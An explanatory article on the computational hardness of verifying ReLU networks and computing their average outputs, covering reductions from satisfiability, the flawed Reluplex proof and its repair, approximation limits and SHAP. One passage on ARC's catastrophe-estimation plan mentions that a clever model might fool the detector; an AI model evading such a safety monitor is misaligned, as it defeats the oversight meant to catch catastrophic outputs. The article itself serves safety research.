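# Computational hardness of verifying and estimating neural network outputs

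## The two questions and what "hard" means

People who want safety guarantees for AI systems need to know whether a neural network can ever produce some forbidden output, and what it outputs on average. A computer can often answer either question for a small network by brute force. But complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems need, shows that no efficient method can answer either question exactly for all networks unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

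### ReLU networks and the two questions

A feed-forward neural network turns one list of numbers into another in a series of steps, or layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result, z. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the hidden units, which sit between input and output, compute max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An output unit may do the same or output z unchanged.

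It can be hard to tell from its weights what even a tiny network computes. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two networks, each with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. The first computes ReLU(x1 - x2) + ReLU(x2) - ReLU(-x2). The last two terms always add up to x2, so the output is exactly the larger of x1 and x2. The second has less tidy weights, such as 0.33 and 1.13. Its outputs on (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) are 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, all close to the maximum, but on (0, 1000) it outputs 997.27, which is almost 3 too low. Someone who had all the weights but tried only the first three inputs might still not know how far the output can stray from the maximum.

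The first question is whether a network's output can stray in this way. Verification is the problem of deciding whether the output has a given property for every input in a given set. Reachability is the complementary problem of deciding whether some input in the set leads to an output that violates the property. With software bugs in mind, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, checked whether a network ever produces a particular bad output. The property can also be robustness (small changes to an image don't change its label) or fairness (a loan decision stays the same when only the applicant's gender changes).

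The second question is "What is the network's expected output?" The expected output is the average output when the inputs are drawn at random from a stated distribution. If the network outputs only 0 or 1, this average is the probability that it outputs 1.

### Why safety work wants answers

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) gives the usual argument for verification, which is that testing a network, or attacking it with hostile inputs, can reveal errors but cannot guarantee that none remain. Sälzer and Lange consider safeguards against undesired outputs indispensable for a classifier that steers a car.

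Estimating a model's average output matters because it could be used to measure the risk of rare disasters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, describes a plan for this in *Competing with sampling* (2025). A second program, the detector, reads the model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The model and detector together form one function, whose average output is the probability of catastrophe. During training, one process would look for input distributions that raise this probability, while another would adjust the model to lower it. ARC grants that a clever enough model might fool the detector, and treats that as a separate problem.

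Both processes need the average. The obvious way to estimate it is sampling, which means running randomly drawn inputs through the system and averaging the results. Sampling works badly when catastrophes are rare. If one input in a million triggers a catastrophe, a hundred thousand random tests have about a 90% chance of finding no catastrophes, but a deployed system that handles a billion requests from the same distribution would fail about a thousand times.

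### Easy problems, hard problems and reductions

Aaronson (2011) explains the convention in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. An algorithm is efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in the problem size n, such as n or n^2, and inefficient if its running time grows exponentially, like 2^n. Aaronson compares the gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length. The convention is rough, since an algorithm that took 1.00000001^n steps would in practice be faster than one that took n^10000. But polynomial time has matched "fast in practice" often enough that theorists are comfortable with the convention.

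P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that an efficient algorithm can check. The standard example is satisfiability. Given a logical formula that joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", the problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes the whole formula true. A satisfying assignment is its own certificate, because anyone can check it by plugging it into the formula. But n variables have 2^n possible assignments, and every known algorithm for finding a satisfying one takes exponential time on some formulas.

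*NP-completeness* (Gaspers, 2019) defines a problem as being in coNP when the same problem with yes and no swapped is in NP. This means that a "no" answer has a certificate. For example, "Is this formula false under every assignment?" is in coNP because a single satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. Nobody has found a kind of proof for a "yes" answer to this question that is always both short and quick to check.

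The class #P (read "sharp P") consists of problems that involve counting certificates, such as the satisfying assignments of a formula. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because the count shows whether any certificate exists, and it appears to be much harder. Seinosuke Toda proved that an efficient way to count would also give an efficient way to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite ladder of classes with NP and coNP near the bottom.

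Theorists use reductions to compare two problems. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast method for B would give a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. The direction is easy to get backwards. A proof that networks are hard to verify starts with a formula and builds a network from it.

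A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Satisfiability was the first known NP-complete problem, and one reduction from it is enough to show that a new problem is NP-hard. coNP-hard and #P-hard are defined the same way for their classes, except that a reduction between counting problems has to let one recover a number.

If P and NP were the same class, these hardness results would no longer show that the problems are intractable. Nobody has proved that the classes differ, but Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists assume they do.

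### A formula written as a network

Take the formula (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3). Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true when both clauses are. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and compute:

- c1 = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - x2)
- c2 = 1 - ReLU(x1 - x3)
- output = ReLU(c1 + c2 - 1)

The number c1 drops to 0 only if x1 and x2 are both 0, which is the one way for the first clause to fail. The second clause fails only if x1 is 1 and x3 is 0, and this is the only case where c2 is 0. The last unit gives 1 if both clauses hold and 0 otherwise. So three ReLU units reproduce the formula on all eight Boolean inputs:

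| x1 | x2 | x3 | c1 | c2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first question is whether the output can be 1. It can, as any of the four rows that end in 1 shows, and this is equivalent to the formula being satisfiable. The second question is what the average output is if all eight inputs are equally likely. Four of the eight rows give 1, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying the average by eight gives the number of satisfying assignments, four.

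The same construction works for a formula of any size. A clause with three parts becomes 1 - ReLU(1 - r1 - r2 - r3), as in Bollig's notes, where each r is a variable or one minus a variable. If the formula has k clauses with values c1, ..., ck, the last unit computes ReLU(c1 + ... + ck - (k - 1)), which is 1 only if every clause holds. The network needs k + 1 ReLU units, so building it takes hardly longer than reading the formula.

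By this reduction, a fast method for deciding whether such a network can output 1 would decide satisfiability, and a fast method for computing its exact average would count satisfying assignments. On Boolean inputs, the first question is therefore NP-hard and the second is #P-hard. The small formula above does not come from a hard family for the first question, because satisfiability is easy when every clause has two parts and becomes NP-complete at three. Exact counting is already #P-hard at two. Real networks also accept fractional inputs, which can make these clause units give wrong results, so the general proof needs an extra device. The counting argument also depends heavily on the average being exact.

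In verification, the hard part is showing that a network never misbehaves. This requires ruling out every input, and the problem is coNP-complete. Showing that a network can misbehave takes only one bad input, which can be checked by running the network once.

### What a worst-case theorem says about one network

These are worst-case results. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Average-case computational complexity* defines worst-case complexity as the largest amount of resources an algorithm uses on any instance of a given size. By this measure, an algorithm is slow if it is slow on just one instance of each size, even if it solves the rest quickly.

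An instance here is a whole network together with the property to check. If P and NP differ, the theorem implies that no algorithm can be both fast and correct on all such instances. It doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify, because hardness in this sense applies only to infinite families of problems, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out when distinguishing complexity theory from neighbouring fields. For one fixed network and one fixed property, the answer is a single yes or no, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the correct answer instantly, but it can be difficult to know which one is correct.

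A problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy on most instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists satisfiability, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, among the problems that known algorithms solve in polynomial time on average or for large groups of practical instances. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Impagliazzo says a central aim of average-case theory is to recognise when a problem that seems difficult, even an NP-complete one, is easy on almost all instances. A claim about almost all instances requires a distribution over them. For networks, that might mean random weights or the weights a particular training procedure tends to produce.

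The word "average" therefore has two separate uses here. The average output is taken over many inputs to one network, while an average-case claim describes how an algorithm performs over many networks. Computing the average output exactly could be #P-hard in the worst case even if some algorithm estimates it well for typical networks.

Some restrictions on the family of networks remove the difficulty. Sälzer and Lange show that reachability takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit. Each unit is either on or off, and for any given on/off pattern the network is a linear function, so linear programming can check that pattern efficiently. Twenty units have at most about a million patterns, but a thousand units can have up to 2^1000. Limiting only the width is not enough, because according to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), the problem is still NP-complete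 for networks four units wide whose depth may grow.

Some of the bad cases can be built deliberately. Much of the cryptography on the internet assumes that nobody can factor large numbers efficiently. An engineer could compile multiplication into a network that outputs 1 exactly when its input encodes a factor of a large number N, greater than 1 and below a stated bound. Deciding whether that network ever outputs 1 means deciding whether N has such a factor. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce such a network, but that doesn't prove it never will. A guarantee meant to cover every network has to cover this one.

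### Explanations

The small network above has a shorter description than its table. It is a switch that outputs x2 when x1 is 0 and x3 when x1 is 1. Someone who knows this can work out the average output without running the network on any input, because x2 and x3 are each 1 half the time, so the output is too.

That description is an explanation of the network, usually written π in work on these questions. Formally, π is a string that an algorithm receives along with the network's weights. One kind of algorithm uses π to check a claim. Here it would substitute x1 = 0 and then x1 = 1, confirm that the explanation is correct in each case, and only then accept that the average is 1/2. Such an algorithm is sound if it never accepts a false claim. Another kind uses π to make an estimate, a best guess that may come without proof.

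The gain can be enormous when the event is rare. ARC imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then one in 10^18. Estimating this by sampling would take roughly 10^18 runs, whereas an algorithm that uses this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with around three million samples in all, and multiply them. ARC does not expect real networks to be this simple, or their explanations to be readable by people. An explanation might be as large as the network itself, and only an algorithm would need to read it.

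This changes the problem that the hardness theorems address. The theorems apply to algorithms that receive only a network and must give the exact answer every time, for any network. A guarantee based on an explanation could be weaker. It might allow occasional errors, cover only trained networks, or give an approximate value instead of an exact one. But it also requires someone to find the explanation, a difficulty the theorems do not address, and a short π is useless if it takes too long to find. Do the hardness theorems limit every guarantee based on explanations, or only those that require certainty and exactness for all networks?

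## Proofs that exact verification is hard

A network that copies a formula, like the three-unit one above, is guaranteed to give the right answer only when every input is 0 or 1. Real networks also accept fractions, and the first proof that verification is hard handled them incorrectly. Katz, Barrett and colleagues published it in *Reluplex* (2017), a paper mainly about a working solver with the same name. The theorem is correct, but both halves of the proof had gaps, and filling them shows where the difficulty of verification comes from.

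The theorem is about reachability. Given a ReLU network and linear inequalities on its inputs and outputs, the problem is to decide whether any input that satisfies the input inequalities produces an output that satisfies the output inequalities. To check safety, one chooses output inequalities that describe the forbidden outputs. Proving that reachability is NP-complete requires showing that every "yes" instance has a short certificate and that satisfiability reduces to reachability.

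### Certificates for a bad input

According to Sälzer and Lange, Katz and colleagues used the obvious certificate, the bad input itself. Their method is to guess an input, run the network on it and check the output. A certificate has to be short, but an input is a list of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. The argument therefore needs a bound on the number of digits, and the original proof doesn't give one.

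Sälzer and Lange use a different certificate, a list of which ReLU units are on, with one bit per unit. Once the list is fixed, the equation y = max(0, z) for each unit becomes linear, with z ≥ 0 and y = z if the unit is on, and z ≤ 0 and y = 0 if it is off. Together with the input and output conditions, these constraints form a linear program, and polynomial-time algorithms can decide whether it has a solution. Any solution includes a bad input.

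For example, take the network ReLU(1/2 - x) + ReLU(x - 1/2), which has one input and two ReLU units, and ask whether its output can be 1/2. There are four on/off patterns to try:

| ReLU(1/2 - x) | ReLU(x - 1/2) | allowed x | output | can it be 1/2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x ≤ 1/2 | 1/2 - x | yes, at x = 0 |
| off | on | x ≥ 1/2 | x - 1/2 | yes, at x = 1 |
| on | on | x = 1/2 | 0 | no |
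| off | off | x = 1/2 | 0 | no |

The answer is yes, and either of the top two patterns certifies it. By a standard result, a linear program that has a solution also has one made of reasonably short fractions, so a bad input works as a certificate too. The original proof left out this step.

The difficulty comes from the exponential number of possible on/off patterns for the ReLU units. Linear programming handles the continuous range of inputs for each pattern, so a network with no ReLU units would need only one linear program.

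### The flaw in the reduction

The hardness part of the proof reduces from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula whose clauses each have three literals can be satisfied. It adds up the values of the clause units from earlier, 1 - ReLU(1 - r1 - r2 - r3), to get an output y. If the formula has m clauses and the inputs are all 0 or 1, then y = m exactly when every clause is true.

The reduction then has to exclude fractional inputs. Linear inequalities on the inputs can't do this, because any set of them that allows both 0 and 1 also allows everything in between. A small example shows what goes wrong. These four clauses cover every combination of signs for two variables:

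- x1 or x2
- x1 or not x2
- not x1 or x2
- not x1 or not x2

Every assignment of truth values makes one of them fail, so the formula is unsatisfiable. But at the input (1/2, 1/2), every variable and every negated variable has the value 1/2. Each clause unit then computes 1 - ReLU(1 - 1/2 - 1/2), which is 1. The total is 4, just as if all four clauses held. (Writing one part of each clause twice turns them into three-part clauses, and the total is still 4.)

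To guard against this, Katz and colleagues attached a small extra network, called a gadget, to each input x. The gadget computes ReLU(ε - x) + ReLU(x + ε - 1) for some small ε, and the reduction requires the result to be between 0 and ε. They claimed that, for x between 0 and 1, this happens only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that x = 2ε gives 0, which is within the permitted range. Every x from 0 to 1 passes if ε is at most 1/2. The input (1/2, 1/2) therefore passes too, so under the reduction, the four clauses count as satisfiable.

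Their repair is to use the two-unit network from the table, minus 1/2:

bool(x) = ReLU(1/2 - x) + ReLU(x - 1/2) - 1/2

This equals |x - 1/2| - 1/2, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The repaired reduction requires an input at which every bool gadget outputs exactly 0 and y = m. The gadgets output -1/2 at (1/2, 1/2), so that input no longer counts. A suitable input now exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, which proves that reachability is NP-hard.

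Some hidden units in this construction output z unchanged instead of applying ReLU. This is easy to fix by replacing each such unit with two ReLU units, since z = ReLU(z) - ReLU(-z). Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, note that a later, extended version of the Reluplex paper fixes the gadget slightly differently but leaves the gap in the certificate argument.

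### Why proving safety is the coNP side

A network is safe exactly when the answer to the reachability question is no, so deciding safety is coNP-complete, as Sälzer and Lange observe for properties that must hold on every input.

A program that decides reachability also decides safety if its answer is reversed, so the two problems take the same amount of computing. But one bad input or one on/off pattern of the ReLU units is enough to prove a network unsafe, while proving it safe by ruling out the patterns one at a time means solving up to 2^k linear programs for k units.

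For example, suppose an output of the network for the four clauses is forbidden if both gadgets give 0 and y = 4. The network is safe, and proving this amounts to proving that the formula is unsatisfiable. Four checks are enough for two variables, but with 100 variables there are 2^100 assignments. Known methods do much better than checking them all, but nobody has found a kind of proof whose length is guaranteed not to grow exponentially with the number of variables.

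### How simple can a hard network be?

One might hope that verification is only hard for complicated networks. The repaired reduction already has a small, fixed number of layers, though it needs several outputs and its layers get wider as the formula grows. Sälzer and Lange reduce it to one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, and inputs between 0 and 1, their network computes

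y = (sum over variables of |x - 1/2|) - (sum over clauses of ReLU(1 - r1 - r2 - r3))

using two ReLU units for each absolute value, or 2n + m in total. Each variable contributes at most 1/2 and reaches this only at 0 or 1. Each clause subtracts something unless its parts add up to at least 1. So y can never exceed n/2, and it equals n/2 only if the inputs are all 0 or 1 and satisfy every clause. Asking whether y can reach n/2 is the same as asking whether the formula is satisfiable. For the four clauses above, the expression simplifies to minus the gap between |x1 - 1/2| and |x2 - 1/2|. It is never above 0, and the target is 1.

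This proof depends on the inputs lying between 0 and 1. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) remove that dependence in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. They prove that for any threshold t, and any set of inputs that contains a ball, however small, it is coNP-hard to decide whether the output stays at or below t on the whole set. They describe the case of one hidden layer and one output as previously open, although the construction just given seems to settle it for inputs in the unit cube.

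They start from a problem about graphs. Suppose each edge of a graph has a positive or negative whole-number weight. Is there a way to split the nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight? The network has one input per node, and its output is the sum, over all edges, of the edge's weight times the difference between the two inputs (ignoring sign). For a graph with three nodes this might be

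|x1 - x2| + |x2 - x3| - 3|x1 - x3|

If the nodes in one group have the value 1 and the rest have 0, the output is the total weight between the groups. Here, putting node 2 in a group by itself gives an output of 2.

This construction needs no gadget to exclude fractional inputs, because a fractional input can give a positive output only if some split of the nodes has positive weight. Every output is a sum of split weights, each multiplied by the gap between two consecutive input values. For the input (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), the gap between 0.2 and 0.5 separates nodes 2 and 3 from node 1, a split with weight -2. The gap between 0.5 and 0.9 separates node 2 from the other two, a split with weight 2. The output is 0.3 × (-2) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2.

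The network has no constant terms, so halving all the inputs halves the output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Adding constant terms moves the origin to any chosen point and shifts the threshold from 0 to t, so the shape of the input region doesn't matter. Froese and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer itself.

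The original reduction uses the numbers -1, 0, 1/2 and 1, and this exact combination may be rare in practice. Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability stays NP-hard for networks whose weights and constants all come from the set {-c, 0, d}, for any positive fractions c and d. Their proof uses the input 1/c for true and -d/c^2 for false. The values -c and c alone are enough if the input and output conditions may be arbitrary linear inequalities and not just bounds on single variables. The problem is also still NP-hard for sparse networks, where every unit has at most two inputs with nonzero weight.

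These are separate theorems. The construction with three weight values has eight layers and more than one output, so it doesn't show that a network with one hidden layer and only three weight values is hard to verify.

### One input and four units per layer

All of these constructions give each variable its own input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, preprint, 6 October 2026) shows that a single input between 0 and 1 is enough, in a network with only four units in each layer and no limit on depth.

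The network stores a whole assignment as one number in base 4, with the digit 1 for each true variable and 3 for each false one. The assignment "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. To check a clause, the network extracts the leading digit, updates a flag that records whether the clause is satisfied yet, then multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the digit to bring up the next one. It also puts the old digit back at the end, so after n steps, one per variable, the original number is restored for the next clause. Layer width limits how many numbers the network can keep at once, but this construction needs only a few. Its depth grows in proportion to n times m, where m is the number of clauses.

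Ordinary binary digits wouldn't work here because the leading digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, and a ReLU network's output is continuous. In the base-4 code, numbers that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and numbers that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1, so the network's output can rise gradually from 0 to 1 between 1/2 and 3/4.

Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not codes for any assignment, which causes a problem similar to that of the input (1/2, 1/2). Bournez and colleagues handle it with a map F that removes a number's leading digit if it is 1 or 3 and sends every other number to 1, where it stays. After n applications, the result is 0 only for the 2^n valid codes. F has jumps, which the network replaces with very steep slopes over intervals of width ε. The slopes create false zeros close to codes with fewer than n digits, and another part of the network rounds these to proper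 codes. The fourth unit in each layer carries the result of F to the end, where the network adds it to the number of failed clauses. The output is 0 at some input if the formula is satisfiable, and at least 1/2 everywhere if it is not.

Later layers magnify small errors enormously, so ε has to be tiny. For m clauses over n variables, Bournez and colleagues set it to 4 to the power of -(m^2 + m + 2mn + 2n + 2), which is about 10^-134 for ten clauses over five variables. This is allowed because writing ε as an exact fraction takes a polynomial number of digits. But ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 digits and would round 1/4 - ε to 1/4, so the theorem, which is about exact rational weights, doesn't carry over directly to networks as people normally run them.

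The problem is easy at width 1. The network's output is monotone in its input and, with L layers, has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces, so an algorithm can list them all. How hard the problem is at widths 2 and 3 remains open when any input between 0 and 1 is allowed.

### Cases with fast algorithms

A fixed limit on the number of ReLU units makes reachability easy. A limit on the number of inputs also helps if the network is shallow.

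Froese and colleagues show this for one hidden layer and one output. For a network without constant terms, the question is whether the output can be positive. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a flat boundary through the origin, and these boundaries divide the input space into cones. The network is linear within each cone, so if it is positive anywhere in a cone, it is positive along one of the cone's edges. It is therefore enough to check the edges, and a network with k hidden units and d inputs has at most 2k^(d-1) of them. A thousand units and three inputs give at most two million edges, which a computer can easily check. For a general region and a network with constants, one can solve a linear program for each piece of the input space, and the number of pieces grows no faster than k^d.

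This method stops working when networks are deep. The width-4 networks have only one input, but each application of F can double the number of valid codes the network must distinguish, so n applications produce at least 2^n straight pieces.

Even for shallow networks, polynomial running time for a fixed number of inputs can be a weak guarantee. With ten inputs and a thousand units, the limit on the number of edges is 2 × 10^27. Parameterized complexity, which studies how running time depends on a chosen quantity such as the number of inputs d, has a stricter standard. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time at most f(d) times a polynomial in the network's size, where the polynomial's exponent doesn't grow with d. The function f may be huge, but enlarging the network increases this running time only polynomially.

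Froese and colleagues meet this standard for a related problem, deciding whether a ReLU layer with d inputs and k units is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The problem is coNP-complete in general, but their algorithm solves it in (d + 1)^d steps times a polynomial. They also prove that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can decide injectivity in time 2^o(k + d), where the exponent grows more slowly than k + d. The hypothesis holds that 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n.

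A 2024 paper left open whether verifying a network with one hidden layer and one output has a fixed-parameter algorithm in d. There was some reason to doubt that one exists: the paper cites a proof that a similar-looking problem, finding the smallest set of linearly dependent rows in a matrix, has no such algorithm unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal, and most theorists think they are not.

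### Does an approximate answer help?

Approximating a network's maximum or minimum output is also hard in the worst case, as is approximating how far an input can move before its label changes. Many safety questions don't need exact answers to these problems. For example, it might be enough to know the worst output to within 10%.

Froese and colleagues credit Weng and colleagues (2018) with an early proof that verification is hard to approximate in polynomial time for networks with one output and no limit on the number of layers. Bournez and colleagues prove a specific gap for networks of width 4, using Johan Håstad's theorem that, for any constant η > 0, it is NP-hard to tell a satisfiable 3-SAT formula from one in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + η of the clauses. Their network outputs the number of failed clauses, plus a penalty for inputs that aren't valid codes.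 So it is NP-hard to tell a network whose smallest output is 0 from one whose smallest output is at least (1/8 - η)m, where m is the number of clauses. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the minimum to within an additive error slightly below m/16.

Approximating the maximum output to within a relative error is even harder, even with one hidden layer. For inputs between 0 and 1, the graph network's largest output is the greatest total weight of any split, or 0 if no split has positive weight. Since the weights are whole numbers, this maximum is either 0 or at least 1, and deciding which is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm that always estimated the maximum to within a factor of two, or even a million, could tell the two cases apart.

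The same network can be used to prove that the robustness radius of an input, the distance to the nearest input at which the property fails, is hard to estimate. Suppose a small number δ is subtracted from the graph network's output, and the property is that the output stays at or below 0. At the origin the output is -δ. If some split has positive weight, raising the inputs of one group by slightly more than δ makes the output positive. If no split does, the output never rises above -δ. The radius is therefore either at most δ or infinite, and no efficient algorithm can estimate it to within any fixed factor unless P = NP. The result also holds when the radius is always finite. One more input and one more ReLU unit can make the output turn positive once that input passes some large distance D, so the radius is either at most δ or at least D.

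### Networks that nobody trained

Sälzer and Lange think their hardness results matter in practice because real networks easily meet the structural conditions in their theorems. They also think it unlikely that anyone will find a useful class of networks for which reachability is easy.

This is convincing if a "class" means an architecture. The problem stays hard under any restriction on depth, width or weight values that still allows the formula networks. But these are worst-case results. Every network in these proofs is built from a formula or a graph, with weights chosen so that the output encodes the answer. None of the networks were trained on data, and none of the proofs involve a distribution over networks.

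The reductions don't show that trained networks are hard to verify. That would require showing that training tends to produce networks that encode hard problems, or proving hardness directly for typical weights.

The properties in these theorems are linear inequalities on inputs and outputs, but in practice some properties are hard to write that way. Sälzer and Lange give the example of a network that classifies X-ray images, where the relevant condition is that the image shows a bone with a hairline fracture. Nobody knows how to write that condition as inequalities on pixels, so a faster verifier would not help.

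## Proofs that exact averages are hard, and what sampling still achieves

The verification proofs needed gadgets that exclude every fractional input, because a single bad input makes a network unsafe. A proof that expected outputs are hard to compute can allow fractional inputs as long as they are rare, since inputs with almost no probability have almost no effect on an average.

### Counting by averaging

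As the three-variable example showed, a formula network's average output over uniform random bits is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n, where n is the number of variables. Computing this average exactly is hard because counting the satisfying assignments of a formula with three-part clauses is #P-complete, as Leslie Valiant proved in 1979.

In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (2019), Baluta, Shen and colleagues proved a result of this kind for binarized networks, whose hidden units output only 1 or -1. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), Marzari, Corsi and colleagues did so for the problem of counting the inputs on which a ReLU network violates a safety property. Dividing this count by the number of allowed inputs gives the violation rate, the probability that a random allowed input violates the property.

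In their proof, Marzari and colleagues reuse the clause units of Katz and colleagues and restrict the inputs to 0 and 1. They remark that a fine grid of values would also work, but that needs an extra device, because a grid that includes 1/2 would count the input (1/2, 1/2) as satisfying the four contradictory clauses discussed above.

### Continuous inputs

Suppose each input is uniform between 0 and 1. A threshold at 1/2 would turn it into a fair coin flip, but a ReLU network can't compute a threshold, because its output is continuous. Two ReLU units can compute a steep ramp instead:

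ramp(x) = ReLU(K(x - 1/2) + 1/2) - ReLU(K(x - 1/2) - 1/2)

This is 0 until x reaches 1/2 - 1/(2K), rises with slope K, and is 1 from 1/2 + 1/(2K) onwards. We put a ramp in front of each input of the formula network. Each input lands on the sloping part with probability 1/K, so the probability that at least one does is at most n/K. If none does, the formula network receives only 0s and 1s and its output is correct. Otherwise its output is still between 0 and 1, because every clause value is, so it is wrong by at most 1. The expected output therefore differs from the fraction of satisfying assignments by at most n/K.

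Choosing K = n × 2^(n+2) makes this error at most 2^-n/4. Multiplying the expected output by 2^n then gives a number within 1/4 of the count, so rounding it gives the exact count. K grows exponentially with n, but writing it down takes only slightly more than n binary digits, so the network's description is not much longer than the formula. For the three-variable formula from the start, K is 96. The expected output is between 15/32 and 17/32, and eight times that is between 3.75 and 4.25, which rounds to the correct count of 4.

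Rounding would still give the right count if an algorithm's answers were off by less than 2^-(n+2), so guaranteeing an additive error this small is also #P-hard. The argument also works for inputs with a standard Gaussian distribution if the ramp is centred at 0.

Computing exact averages is hard even when the ramps are gentle rather than exponentially steep. Let t = 1/K, where K is the slope of the ramps. Each ramp outputs a fair random bit with probability 1 - t and a uniform number between 0 and 1 with probability t. The expected output is therefore a polynomial in t of degree at most n, and its value at t = 0 is the average over Boolean inputs. Someone with a fast method for exact averages could apply it to n + 1 networks with slopes 1, 2, ..., n + 1, fit the polynomial and evaluate it at t = 0.

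For the formula "x1 and x2", the network is ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1), with a ramp on each input. Ramp slopes of 1, 2 and 3 give average outputs of 1/6, 11/48 and 13/54. If t is 1 divided by the slope, the quadratic through these three points is 1/4 - t^2/12. At t = 0 it equals 1/4, which is correct because one of the four assignments satisfies the formula.

Like the verification theorems, these are worst-case results, so they don't settle whether random networks are hard. However, random instances are about as hard as the worst ones for at least one #P-hard problem, computing the permanent of a matrix modulo a large prime.

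### The average inside SHAP scores

SHAP is a popular method for explaining a single prediction. It gives each input feature a score based on how much the model's expected output changes when that feature's value becomes known. The scores add up to the prediction minus the expected output. Anyone who can compute all the scores can therefore find the expected output by running the model once and subtracting the sum of the scores from the prediction.

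Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove the converse for independent features, also by interpolation. For yes-or-no features, they change each feature's probability p of being 1 to (p + z)/(1 + z), compute the expected output for n + 1 values of z, and solve a system of linear equations for the sums that the scores require.

So computing SHAP scores is as hard as computing averages, up to a polynomial factor. It takes polynomial time for linear regression and decision trees, but it is #P-hard for networks with sigmoid units, which use a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) extends this hardness to binarized networks with one hidden layer. SHAP scores explain one prediction, whereas π describes the network's structure.

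### One neuron is enough

On Boolean inputs, even the average of a single ReLU unit is #P-hard to compute exactly. Suppose the weights w and the number b are integers. The weighted sum w·x is then an integer too, and

ReLU(w·x - b + 1) - ReLU(w·x - b)

is 1 if w·x is at least b and 0 otherwise. Taking averages gives

E[ReLU(w·x - b + 1)] - E[ReLU(w·x - b)] = Pr[w·x ≥ b]

Here E means the average over uniform random bits. If we had a fast method for computing the average of one unit, we could find this probability by running it twice.

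Here is the calculation for weights 1, 2 and 3 and b = 3:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | w·x | ReLU(w·x - 2) | ReLU(w·x - 3) | difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The two averages are 11/8 and 6/8. Their difference is 5/8 because five of the eight subsets of {1, 2, 3} add up to at least 3. The other three would fit in a bag that holds a weight of 2. Counting the subsets that fit is the counting version of the knapsack problem, which is #P-complete.

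Van den Broeck and colleagues prove the same for a single sigmoid unit, using the problem of counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the list 1, 2, 3, each group must add up to 3. Their unit applies the sigmoid to 10(x1 + 2x2 + 3x3) - 35, which gives almost 0 for subsets that add up to 3 or less and almost 1 for the rest. If a subset and its complement have different sums, exactly one of them gives almost 1. If both add up to 3, both give almost 0. The average would therefore be about 1/2 if no subset added up to 3, and each subset that does lowers it by about 1/16. Here the average is about 0.376, close to 3/8, so there are two such subsets, {3} and {1, 2}. A steeper sigmoid makes the error small enough for longer lists.

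*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how hard it is to answer questions about them, such as how many Boolean inputs a model accepts. It shows that counting these inputs is #P-complete both for a perceptron, which is a single unit with a threshold, and for ReLU networks with many layers, so by this measure a perceptron is no easier to understand than a deep network.

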